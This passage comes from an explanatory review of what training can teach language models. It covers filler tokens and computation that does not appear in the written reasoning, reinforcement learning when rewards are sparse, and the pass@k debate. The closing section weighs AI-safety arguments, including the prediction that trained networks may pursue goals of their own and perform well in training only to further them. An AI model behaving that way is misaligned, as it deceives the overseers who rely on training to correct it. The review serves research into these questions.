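- **Most written reasoning is serial.** People usually choose each step in the light of the previous result. Filler positions cannot imitate this, because they all have to work at the same time.

A test of the second reason replaced the written pair sums with solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results. In eight of nine runs, the networks did not learn to use the dots. The network in the remaining run scored above 95%, but it still reached 93% with only a tenth of the dots, so it hardly needed them.

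Pfau and colleagues noted that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler, but warned against extrapolating from this to larger models. They expected models to learn to benefit from filler if ordinary text contained enough problems with parallel solutions and enough examples of how to solve them.

### Gains without special training

Brauer and colleagues recount that Ryan Greenblatt later found such gains in Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. On three-step questions, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34%.

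Brauer and colleagues tested three open models on tasks with known intermediate results:

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to one recalled fact | 54% → 72% | not reported | not reported |
| Add two recalled facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% | 39% → 48% |
| Give a letter from the name of, say, a state's capital | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% | not reported |
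| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% | 31% → 46% |

Dots, numbers in order and letters in alphabetical order worked about equally well as filler, but scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question did not help, as one would expect if the model uses filler to work on the question.

The gains vary by model and by type of filler. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 45.8% to 57.0% on nested arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication. GLM-5 showed no significant gain on either task. Qwen3-235B gained nothing from the number filler, but a list of animal names helped it count variables in code.

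In their tests with no filler or written steps, GPT-5.5 got 98.5% of four-digit products right and Qwen3.5-397B got 99.3%. They ran both models through an outside service with reasoning switched off, but a copy of Qwen3.5-397B that they hosted themselves scored 90.6%. Some large pretrained models can therefore do what the small networks in the previous section failed to learn from questions and answers.

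### Results stored at the dots

Brauer and colleagues examined what DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 compute at filler positions by passing the internal states through each model's output layer, which shows the token each state most resembles. When DeepSeek V3 added two recalled facts over ten dots, the first number was clearest at the first few dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were present but the sum was missing, so it had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

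To test whether the model uses these results, they then took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and moved the stored states at 100 dots from the first question to the second. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the possible outputs for the second question, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

For sums of two facts, moving only the dots at the 12 positions where the first number was often readable had 93% of the effect of moving all the dots. Moving the dots at the other 41 positions had little effect.

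The chain of equations helps check the claim that filler adds no depth. In one example, ab is 51, da is 2ab − 21, and the model must find 3da − 79. The steps give 102, 81, 243 and 164, each depending on the one before. With filler, these values appeared in the same order across the layers as without it, but were spread over many positions. This looked more like an ordinary single pass with extra room than a written solution. DeepSeek V3 has about 60 layers, enough in principle for four operations in sequence, so more room at each stage could help even though the steps are serial.

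Filler can improve a model's performance even when the model doesn't use the filler positions to work on the question. In one experiment on multiplication, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda prevented Qwen3-235B's filler positions from reading any earlier text, so those positions could not do calculations about the question. Filler still improved the model's performance. They suggest that filler may also help by changing how the model distributes its attention or by shifting positions.

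### How many steps fit into one pass

Some chains of steps are too long for a given number of layers, however much filler the network has. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy possible with a fixed number of layers as the input grows, even if the width grows too. The paper proves that if filler, or anything else that doesn't depend on the content of a model's written reasoning, replaces that reasoning, accuracy cannot exceed this ceiling. The proof applies to every transformer with a fixed number of layers, however it was trained.

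The main test is to find the final orientation of an object with 60 possible orientations, such as an icosahedron, after a sequence of rotations. For long sequences, the best possible accuracy without written steps is essentially chance, or 1 in 60. At the precision assumed in the main theorems, this limit depends on a widely believed but unproved conjecture about shallow circuits.

He and colleagues trained small transformers on this task without written steps, but with the correct orientation as a target after every rotation. The number of rotations they could follow depended on depth:

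| Layers | Rotations followed correctly |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 |
| 4 | about 30 |
| 8 | about 110 |

The number of layers therefore does not have to match the number of steps. Rotations can be combined in pairs, like the permutations described earlier, so a few layers can cover many steps. Chained facts may not allow this, because combining two relations before knowing the person would mean working out the result for every person.

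Even when a network could represent a solution, training can fail to find it. He et al. used a second task with 60 possible answers, which combines the rotations of a tetrahedron with a counter that runs from 0 to 4. Some shallow circuit solves this task at any sequence length. Yet four-layer networks without written steps reached only 25% accuracy on sequences of 128, because they narrowed the answer down to four candidates and guessed. He et al. attribute this to training not finding the circuit, although the circuit may need more than four layers.

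They also trained networks to write only some of the intermediate orientations, at regular intervals. None of these networks beat chance, while networks that wrote every orientation scored 100%. The researchers present this as evidence that written reasoning must get longer as the input does. But a four-layer network could follow about 30 rotations when it had a target after each one, so where the gaps were shorter than that, a lack of depth is unlikely to explain the failure, and a lack of intermediate targets would explain it better.

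The same caution applies to their tests of Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Without written reasoning, or with filler in its place, none scored above 3%, even on four rotations. The models had apparently not learned to solve this kind of problem in one pass, although their depth probably allows it. An eight-layer network can learn to follow about 110 rotations, and the Qwen3 models did equally badly on tasks with shallow solutions.

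### Explanations for the reversal

The newer results do not refute the 2024 experiment, because Pfau and colleagues trained small networks from random weights on a single task, whereas the later models had already learned a great deal before being given filler. The newer results do show that findings from those small networks, and from Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, do not hold for language models in general.

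Size may help explain why some models gain more than others, since larger models have more layers for successive lookups and more capacity to store a fact where later layers can use it. But size alone is not enough. Brauer and colleagues found only a small gain on one task and none on addition in Qwen 3 480B, while the somewhat larger Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3 gained on both. Developers do not publish the sizes of the Claude and Gemini models, so we cannot compare all the models by size.

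More varied data could have a similar effect to Yao and colleagues' staged training. A large collection of text contains single facts, short chains and longer ones, and a model may learn lookups from the easier cases that it can reuse in the harder ones. The same fact also appears in many contexts, which might explain why models combine real facts more easily than invented ones. This explanation fits the controlled studies best, but nobody has tested it on the models that gain from filler.

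Training on written reasoning might teach a model intermediate steps that it later performs internally. Deng and colleagues produced this effect by gradually removing the written steps from multiplication problems. But reinforcement learning on written reasoning is not necessary, since DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 had no such training and still gained. Their ordinary training data probably included many worked solutions, but these are mostly serial, and serial solutions did not teach the network to use dots in Pfau and colleagues' experiment. A model that already has useful lookups may need less help than one that starts from random weights.

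Memorised shortcuts can inflate scores on questions about real people and places, including Gemini 3 Pro's 18% without filler. They explain the rise to 34% with filler less well, because the questions were the same and the filler contained no clues. They cannot explain the gains on equations, which used random numbers and meaningless variable names.

Direct training has not reproduced the effect. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda trained Qwen3-235B to use filler, both by imitation and by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning improved the model's results on the tasks and made it strongly favor certain kinds of filler, but neither method produced a lasting advantage over answering immediately. The study covers only one model, but it shows that rewarding correct answers after filler does not always teach a large pretrained network to benefit from the filler.

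To separate these explanations, researchers would need models of several sizes trained on the same data, and models of one size trained with different amounts of written reasoning. By testing the models with filler at many points during training, they could see when the ability appears and whether it appears in every run.

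## Reinforcement learning when success is rare

In most of the cases so far, the training data included the output the network should have produced. In reinforcement learning (RL), the network produces its own answers, a checker gives each one a score called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use RL to make language models better at mathematics and programming, where software can check a final answer.

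The network therefore learns only from answers it already produces. Some parameter setting might solve every problem, but if the current weights never produce a correct answer, the rewards contain no information about where that setting is.

### The policy gradient

Let π(y|x) be the probability that the network gives answer y to question x, and let the reward r(y) be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is then the probability p of answering correctly. RL raises it by following the policy gradient:

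gradient of p = average over the network's own answers of r(y) · gradient of log π(y|x).

In reinforcement learning, each answer adds to the gradient the direction that would make it more likely, multiplied by its reward. Only correct answers contribute, and they make up a share p of all answers. *RL2ML* (2026) explains that supervised training on the right answer instead follows the gradient of log p, which is 1/p times as large. If one answer in 10,000 is correct, the supervised gradient is 10,000 times as large.

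Take a single yes-or-no choice, where the network computes a score z and gives the right answer with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Gradient flow changes the score at these rates:

- Supervised training: dz/dt = 1 − p
- Expected reward: dz/dt = p(1 − p)

Solving the two equations gives the time until the network is right half the time:

| Success rate at the start | Supervised training | Expected reward |
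|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.9 | 25 |
| 1% | 5.6 | 108 |
| 0.01% | 10.2 | 10,017 |

While the success rate p is small, RL increases it at a rate of about p². Each weight in the opening section's product of three weights grows in the same way, so there is a similar plateau here. Starting from 0.01%, p takes 9,909 units of time to reach 1%, then another 108 to reach 50%.

### Groups in which every attempt fails

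The calculation above uses exact averages, but a real run has to estimate them from a limited number of attempts. GRPO, a common RL method for language models, samples a group of answers to each question and compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model has the most to learn from the hardest questions, but these are also the most likely to give no signal.

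If the model makes 16 attempts per question and each has a 5% chance of success, all 16 fail 44% of the time. At a 0.01% chance of success, all 16 fail 99.8% of the time, so the model learns from only about one group of 16 in 626.

Giving rare successes more weight helps by a limited amount. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expands log p into a series and shows that ordinary RL follows only the first term. Its method uses as many terms as there are attempts in a group. With 16 attempts, this makes the average gradient at most 16 times larger, so the 10,017 units in the table fall to a little over 600. The figure stays well above 10 because a group without a success still contributes nothing to the gradient.

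### Counting the successes a run needs

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured how many successful groups a run needs. The researchers trained small transformers on text games in which, for example, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After the key has failed twice, the hammer is the better choice. The researchers controlled how often the training games showed a player switching to the hammer.

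When one in 23 of these decisions showed the switch, the models learned it through RL in 9 of 10 runs with small groups. When one in 232 or fewer did, the models learned it in none of 90 runs. RL even reduced the models' small probability of using the hammer by a quarter to a half, because using the key still earned most of the rewards.

Before each run, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues calculated how many groups should contain at least one attempt that switched and won. Across 400 runs, this number predicted the outcome well:

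| Expected successful groups | Share of runs that learned to switch |
|---|---|
| about 10 | 10% |
| about 35 | 50% |
| about 80 | 90% |

The number of groups matters more than the number of attempts, because a second success in the same group adds little. With 102,400 attempts in total, 9 of 10 runs succeeded with groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256. Longer training also helped. With four to eight times the original budget, the models in 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that they had seen in one of 232 decisions.

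If the same threshold held for a language model with groups of 16, the model would need about 63 groups for an even chance of learning at a success rate of 5%, and about 22,000 at 0.01%. These figures are rough because the threshold changed with the learning rate, optimiser and model size, and the largest model tested had 85 million parameters.

In 53 of 210 runs, the model learned to switch to the alternative tool for all nine tested obstacles, and in 138 it learned to do so for none. In one successful run, the model learned to use the alternative tool on an obstacle where it had never tried that tool during RL. A success can therefore teach a general habit, so the success rate on one kind of problem may underestimate what the model will learn about it.

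### A proof that easy examples are needed

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, proved that the difficulty of the training examples can decide whether RL teaches step-by-step reasoning. In their task, the input lists the links of two chains in any order, followed by a starting point. The network must name the end of the chain that contains this point. Suppose the chains are

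3 → 7 → 1 → 5 and 8 → 2 → 6 → 4,

and the starting point is 7. The network can write 1 and then 5. It may write as many intermediate points as it likes, and its answer is the first chain end that it writes. The reward depends only on whether that end is the right one.

Assuming a widely believed conjecture about shallow circuits, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can reliably answer without writing intermediate points when the chain is long enough. A one-layer transformer that writes them can get arbitrarily close to perfect, either by following the links forward or by wandering back and forth along the correct chain until it happens to reach the end. Both methods earn nearly the full reward.

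The two main theorems describe gradient flow from a network that already slightly prefers forward steps to backward ones:

- **With easy examples.** Suppose a fixed share of the examples start within a fixed distance of the end. The network then learns to step forward almost every time, and the training time grows only as the square of the chain length n. It can also follow chains from starting points farther away than any in training.
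- **Without easy examples.** Suppose every example starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain away from the end. The gradient is then exponentially small in n, and the network's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n.

Success is not rare in this task, because a network that wanders at random still reaches the correct end about half the time. The difficulty is that these successes say little about which steps were good. In a simplified version, the network makes a random jump with probability q at each step and otherwise moves forward. After any jump, it is equally likely to finish at either end. If the correct end is m steps away, the average reward is

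½ + ½(1 − q)^m.

With q = 0.2, the slope of the reward with respect to q has magnitude 0.8 when the end is two steps away, 0.0004 at 50 steps and about 10⁻⁸ at 100 steps. The network can learn from short examples not to jump, and it can then handle long ones too. This resembles the curricula in supervised training described earlier, but here the network is never shown a correct intermediate step.

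The proof covers a one-layer network with simplified attention, exact gradients and some weights fixed in advance. The part showing that learning succeeds also excludes examples of medium difficulty, though learning still worked in experiments that included them.

Ran-Milo and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, to solve systems of equations in which variables depend on one another. They tested it on problems of complexity 15:

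| Complexity of the training problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15, mixed equally | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10, mixed equally | 91.6% |

Training only on easier problems gave much better results than training only on the hard problems in the test. The hard-only run had levelled off, so a few more steps would probably not have closed the gap. The same model reached 96.2% with other data, so better parameter settings existed that the hard-only run did not find. That run still solved about half the problems, a much milder failure than the theorem describes for long chains. Training only on very simple problems did not work either.

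Rewarding individual steps can also avoid the need for exponentially many attempts. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) proved this for a simplified linear model in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*. When only final answers are rewarded, improving beyond what the starting model can already do may take a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the length of the answer. For instance, a model that gets each of 20 steps right half the time gets all of them right about once in a million attempts. If it receives a reward after every step, it needs about two attempts to get each step right.

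### Pass@k and the case that RL adds nothing new

These results bear on a dispute about whether RL gives language models new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. The main evidence comes from a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Researchers estimate it by making n attempts at each problem, counting the c correct ones, and averaging

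1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, for example, pass@5 is 78%.

Pass@1 measures how reliably the model solves problems in a single try, while pass@256 indicates which problems it can solve at least once in 256 tries. If RL only makes existing solutions more frequent, pass@1 should rise and pass@256 should not.

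Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They compared models before and after RL, mostly versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The models after RL did better with one attempt, but the originals, called base models, caught up and overtook them as k increased. In one series on mathematics problems used in training, a 7-billion-parameter model scored:

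| RL steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

On 30 problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the RL model solved 19, all among those 23. Lucky guesses can inflate such counts, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest problems that the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of 25 problems, the base model had produced at least one valid solution.

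Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned high probability to the RL model's solutions, though they tested this on only two problems. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, raised the whole pass@k curve. They concluded that distillation can give a model new ways of reasoning, while current RL methods stay within what the base model can already do.

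### Problems that the base model never solved

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this conclusion on puzzles that the model could not have seen. They adapted *Manufactoria*, a game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a programming language for the solutions. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept robots whose tape contains a given pattern. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles with 128 attempts at each.

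Sun and colleagues first used RL with a reward only for fully correct programs, and the model made no progress. They then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. The programs improved for about 100 steps, but almost none were fully correct. After the researchers switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The trained model solved the whole test set, so the run without partial rewards had missed a solution that the same network can represent.

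Each training step made 768 attempts, so even a success rate of 0.01% would have produced a correct program about once every 13 steps. The partial rewards only had to raise the success rate enough for RL to build on it. Sun and colleagues call the late jump grokking, but the training reward was flat beforehand, so the pattern looks more like the plateau in sparse parity than the delay after memorisation in modular addition.

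Training on a related family of puzzles also led to success, but training on an equally difficult, unrelated family did not. On a harder family, the model never produced a fully correct program, even with partial rewards.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found that easier problems could help where other methods failed. Their model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, had to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to the end of one of its branches. When the graph had ten branches of ten nodes each, the model never succeeded, so ordinary RL taught it nothing. Three methods designed to reward useful steps or encourage varied answers also failed.

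Two of these methods judge a step by whether attempts that continue from it succeed more often. When every continuation fails, all steps look equally bad. Sun and colleagues' partial rewards avoided this problem because a program can pass some tests without being fully correct. Prakash and Buvanesh also used stronger models to continue the attempts, which produced some nonzero rewards, but the trained model's answers often turned into repeated words.

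Making half of the training graphs smaller, with five branches of five nodes, allowed ordinary RL to solve the large ones. Other easy graphs did not help:

| Easier graphs in the mixture | What the model learned | Large graphs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 branches of 5 nodes | A search that also works on larger graphs | Solved |
| 2 branches of 5 nodes | To try only two branches | Not solved |
| 5 branches of 2 nodes | To look up the answer in the list of links | Not solved |

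An easier task is therefore useful only if solving it requires the method that the harder task needs.

In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues found problems that the model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and continued with RL. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. Because the training included a teacher's solutions, the result is compatible with Yue and colleagues' view that new methods have to come from outside the model.

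Longer training may be enough in some cases. Sun and colleagues cite ProRL, which extended RL training and reported progress on puzzles where the base model did poorly. *KARL* (2026) reports that an RL-trained search agent did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen. But sixteen attempts are too few to rule out that the base model could have solved the same tasks with a few hundred.

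### Gains and losses in the same run

Pass@256 can stay flat or fall even when a model learns to solve new problems during RL, because the model can also lose the ability to solve others. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that GRPO training made a model newly able to solve 5.4% of problems and unable to solve 6.3% that it had solved before. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) also describes problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts and that became solvable during ordinary RL, while other problems stopped being solvable.

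Some of these changes could be due to chance. If a model solves a problem in 0.2% of attempts, it has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and a 40% chance of solving the problem at least once in another 256. Retesting the base model on the same problems would show how many gains to expect without any training.

In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) examined how much of the evidence for the base models' advantage could also be chance. Yang retested nine public RL models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, with the usual limits on answer length. Only one showed a statistically supported switch from leading its base model with few attempts to trailing it with many, and that result lost its statistical support after correction for the number of tests.

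The length limit also distorted the comparison, because base models tend to write longer answers. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit in 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for its RL version. Yang then used 1,060 new competition problems and a limit of about 32,000 tokens. Two RL models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts. For two with 7 billion parameters, the results did not support a similar loss with up to 128 attempts.

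On average, RL improved the model's success rate on hard problems. The losses came from 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve, where the RL model kept giving the same wrong answer. The base model had solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After RL, the model solved the first in 105 of 128 attempts and the second in none.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests a reason for this split. In its experiments on one family of models, RL helped when the base model's most common answer was correct and hurt when the correct answer appeared but was less common. If so, a model can lose a solution it already had, even though keeping it would have earned more reward.

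Yang also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model under controlled conditions and tested it with up to 4,096 attempts at each of 3,000 problems. All four GRPO versions fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts and stayed behind. A version trained on worked solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout. The pattern Yue and colleagues reported therefore occurs in some models, but it does not show that RL leaves the set of solvable problems unchanged.

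### How rare a success can be

A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so with enough attempts a base model would solve any problem that has a short enough written solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and restrict their claim to realistic numbers of attempts. Whether an ability counts as new therefore depends partly on the number of attempts, k. If RL raises the success rate on a problem from 0.01% to 50%, the ability to solve it will usually look new in a test with 256 attempts, where the base model has only a 2.5% chance of solving it. With 100,000 attempts, the base model would almost certainly solve it.

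The model Sun and colleagues tested failed in all 12,800 attempts across the test set, which is a stronger result than failure on a single problem. Its average success rate was therefore probably below 0.023%, though it may not have been zero.

The expected number of successes during training is a better predictor of whether RL will find a solution than whether the base model can solve the problem at all. With 768 attempts per step, a success rate of 0.01% gives about 77 successes in 1,000 steps. At a rate of one in a billion, the first success would take about 1.3 million steps on average, unless partial rewards or easier problems raised the rate first.

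## Two arguments about advanced AI that rest on the inference

Writers on AI safety have used the three-step argument to predict what training will eventually produce. One prediction is that networks trained to predict text will surpass the people who wrote it. Another is that training will produce networks that search internally for plans, or that pursue goals of their own and perform well in training to further those goals. For parity or multiplication, researchers can write down a good parameter setting and check whether training reaches it. Nobody can do that for these traits, so the predictions depend more heavily on assumptions about what gradient descent can find.

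### Text that is easier to write than to predict

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of advanced AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that training on human text does not limit a network to human-level capability. His main point is that a text can be harder to predict than to write.

Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The author chose the primes first and then multiplied them. A network that processes text from left to right receives the product first, so it has to factor the product to predict what follows. Similarly, a list of hashes, each followed by its plaintext, is easy to write, but predicting the plaintext from the hash means breaking the hash function.

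Yudkowsky also gives more ordinary examples. The results section of a scientific paper depends on how the experiment came out, which perhaps no human could have predicted. A writer can work on a passage for days, while the network has a fixed number of layers in which to predict each token. The network also has to predict which mistakes people make, and it may do so without being prone to them itself, just as an actress can convincingly play someone's errors without being prone to them.

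He concludes that the training task is "harder than being an actual human". But he concedes that GPT models will not learn to factor large numbers. His examples support the claim that a superhuman ability would lower the loss, but they do not show whether training reaches it.

### Three floors under the loss

The claim that the loss can keep falling beyond the human level could refer to any of three limits:

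- the lowest loss that a predictor could reach with unlimited computation
- the lowest loss that some parameter setting of the given network achieves
- the loss that training reaches with the steps and data available

Each limit is at least as high as the one before. They differ on a list of products of 100-digit primes, each followed by its factors. There are about 4 × 10⁹⁷ such primes, so a predictor that cannot factor has a loss of roughly 320 bits on the first factor. Each bit of loss halves the probability that the predictor assigned to the right answer.

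| | Loss on the first factor | Loss on the second factor |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computation | at most 1 bit | 0 |
| Best setting of a practical network | roughly 320 bits | probably close to 0 |
| Network after training | roughly 320 bits | between 0 and 320 bits |

With unlimited computation, the only uncertainty is which prime comes first. The second row assumes that no practical network can factor such numbers, but the network could still compute the second factor by dividing the product by the first. Training might not find a way to divide such long numbers, since small transformers failed to learn even four-digit multiplication from questions and answers alone.

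Yudkowsky's examples of primes and hashes concern unlimited computation. They refute the claim that the lowest possible loss corresponds to human ability, but they provide little evidence about the other two limits. Probably no network of feasible size could recover the plaintext from a secure hash.

### Gains from partial skill

Factoring also gives gradient descent little to build on. If a product of large primes ends in 1, the last digits of its factors are 1 and 1, 3 and 7, 7 and 3, or 9 and 9. The first factor is equally likely to end in any of the four digits, so learning this rule lowers the loss by two bits on the second factor but not at all on the first. The same pattern holds for the last two digits, the last three and so on.

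Such lists are also rare. If they made up one token in a billion and perfect factoring lowered the loss on each of those tokens by ten bits, the average loss would fall by only a hundred-millionth of a bit.

In most text, even a partial skill lowers the loss. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that listens to someone inventing nonsense words and gives a probability of 20% to the next one, "mongo". A network that raised its probability for "mongo" from one in a million to one in a thousand would cut its loss on the word from about 20 bits to 10. Reaching 20% would cut it to 2.3. The network could get part of the way there by learning which sounds the speaker prefers.

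The case for superhuman prediction is much weaker for prime factors than for news, experiments and people's habits, which all have causes that a network can model more or less accurately. Each improvement lowers the loss a little, and nothing special happens at the human level.

The order of information in a text can help too. One commenter on the essay points out that a page about chess may name the winner before listing the moves. A network trained on many such pages could learn which moves tend to win, and then play well when told that its side wins. Another commenter doubts that the network would match a program built to win, because it would still be learning from human games. Knowing the winner helps the network choose among moves that people play, but it would have to generalise further to find moves that people never play.

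### How far the network is from perfect prediction

Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what their developers intend, agrees in a comment on the essay that GPT is best understood as a predictor, and he expects that it would become much smarter than humans in the limit. But he doubts that the difficulty of perfect performance matters much for a network that is nowhere near it. He thinks reaching GPT-4's actual loss on text is probably much easier than performing at a human level on the task that humans face.

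In one extreme example, players of rock paper scissors see their opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but a network can win a third of the games by ignoring the message, without learning anything difficult. There are hardly any strategies between ignoring the message and breaking the encryption, so gradient descent has no slope to follow.

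Another commenter objects to the comparison with humans because brains also learn partly by reducing errors in their predictions of what the senses will report. This task has no ceiling either, since doing it perfectly would include predicting the readings of a particle detector. Humans then differ from GPT in the data they predict, their architecture and their resource limits. A predictor with limited resources would devote little of its capacity to made-up words, where small gains require a lot of capacity.

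This commenter accepts that human ability is not the upper limit for predicting text, but disputes how much can be inferred from the task alone about the network that training produces.

Christiano also asks where a model's most useful thinking comes from. A model could predict the outcome of a news story directly, or it could predict how a person would reason about the story step by step. If the second method gives better answers, part of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. Gradient descent can also learn to copy written steps more easily than it can discover them from outcomes, as the multiplication experiments showed. This would help explain how training on text can teach difficult skills, but those skills would depend on methods people have written down.

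### Predicting errors from the training task

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, tested how well the training task predicts what language models can do. Autoregression here means predicting each word from the words before it. They start from the fact that the most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises

P(input | output) · P(output).

If a task has only one correct answer, the first factor alone should determine the output. But a model's estimate of that factor is imperfect, so the second factor, how common the output is as text, can still change the result.

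In one test, GPT-4 had to decode a message about names that "were chanted for security reasons", and wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". Suppose a model assigns the coded letters a probability 19 times as high if the word is "chanted", but based on the rest of the sentence alone, it assigns "changed" 100 times the probability of "chanted". The odds are then 100 to 19 in favor of "changed", so the model gives "chanted" a probability of only 16%.

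McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted that models would do better when the correct answer is likely text and when the task is common in the training data. They expected the probability of the input to matter less. They gave 11 tasks to five models: Claude 3, Gemini 1.0, Llama 3, GPT-4 and its smaller predecessor GPT-3.5. Some of GPT-4's results were:

| Task | More common case | Less common case |
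|---|---|---|
| Decode a message whose letters are shifted by 13 | 51% (likely sentence) | 13% (unlikely sentence) |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% (likely sentence) | 53% (unlikely sentence) |
| Encode a message by shifting its letters by 13 | 21% (likely sentence) | 11% (unlikely sentence) |
| Translate into Pig Latin | 42% (most common variant) | 23% (rare variant) |

The size of the shift mattered even more. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the most common in web text, but less than 3% on every other shift. One general rule would handle all of them, but it would lower the training loss only slightly because separate skills for the common shifts already provide most of the benefit. Claude 3 did well on some of the rare shifts, which suggests that training can find a more general method.

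McCoy and colleagues compared tasks by how often training provides practice in them, whereas the three-step argument assumes that any ability that lowers the loss will appear. From this comparison they predicted which tasks would be harder, but they did not claim that models could never do them. GPT-4 did much better at the ciphers when asked to work step by step, though frequency still affected its performance.

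Their analysis is a limited test of what next-word prediction produces. They note that other kinds of statistical learning would lead to similar effects, and they left out the later stages of training. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores do not describe current models.

### Why training might produce an inner search

An inner search is a computation inside a network that scores possible plans against some objective and returns the best. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) gives two reasons to expect training to produce networks with an inner search, which it calls mesa-optimizers.

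The first reason is compression. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a short search procedure can replace a long list of answers. Listing every turn in a large maze takes a lot of space, but a short procedure can find a path through any maze. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, a network trained on a single maze might therefore learn to solve any maze. A network also cannot store a move for every chess position, but it can use one search method for all of them.

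The second reason is variety. The paper's toy model has N environments that each need a different policy. Training supplies P bits of optimisation, where one bit halves the number of candidate policies. Building a search that contributes x bits in any environment costs f(x) bits, and training divides the remainder equally among the environments. Each environment therefore gets

(P − f(x))/N + x.

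If P is 10,000 and f(x) is x², for instance, the best amounts of search are:

| Environments | Best x | Bits per environment | Bits per environment without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

Search becomes much more valuable as the number of environments grows. But the model selects the best x, like the "argmin" Shalizi joked about in the opening section, and does not describe how training finds it.

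The paper calls this problem reachability. Gradient descent needs a path along which performance improves almost all the way, but a search algorithm may not improve performance at all until much of it is in place.

In the toy model, for example, suppose that the first 2,000 bits spent building a search bring no benefit. With 100 environments, the total per environment falls from 100 to 80 while training builds this first part, and eventually rises to 105. The best solution still contains a search, but a method that accepts only improvements would stay at 100.

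### Searching on a fixed computing budget

Ivan Vendrov disputes the compression argument in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022). Programmers like short programs because they save programmers' time, and a simple search is often the shortest program that solves a problem. But a program's length does not indicate how long it takes to run. A neural network has a fixed amount of computation for each output, so any computation used for search is unavailable for other methods.

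Vendrov gives the example of a network with 50 serial steps, 100 million multiply-adds per step and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Suppose it compares all plans of five moves, with ten options for each move. It then has 50,000 multiply-adds for each of the 100,000 plans, and only one byte of memory per plan if it considers them all at once. For plans of seven moves, it has 500 multiply-adds per plan. A large collection of rules that lead directly to a good move may make better use of the same computation and memory.

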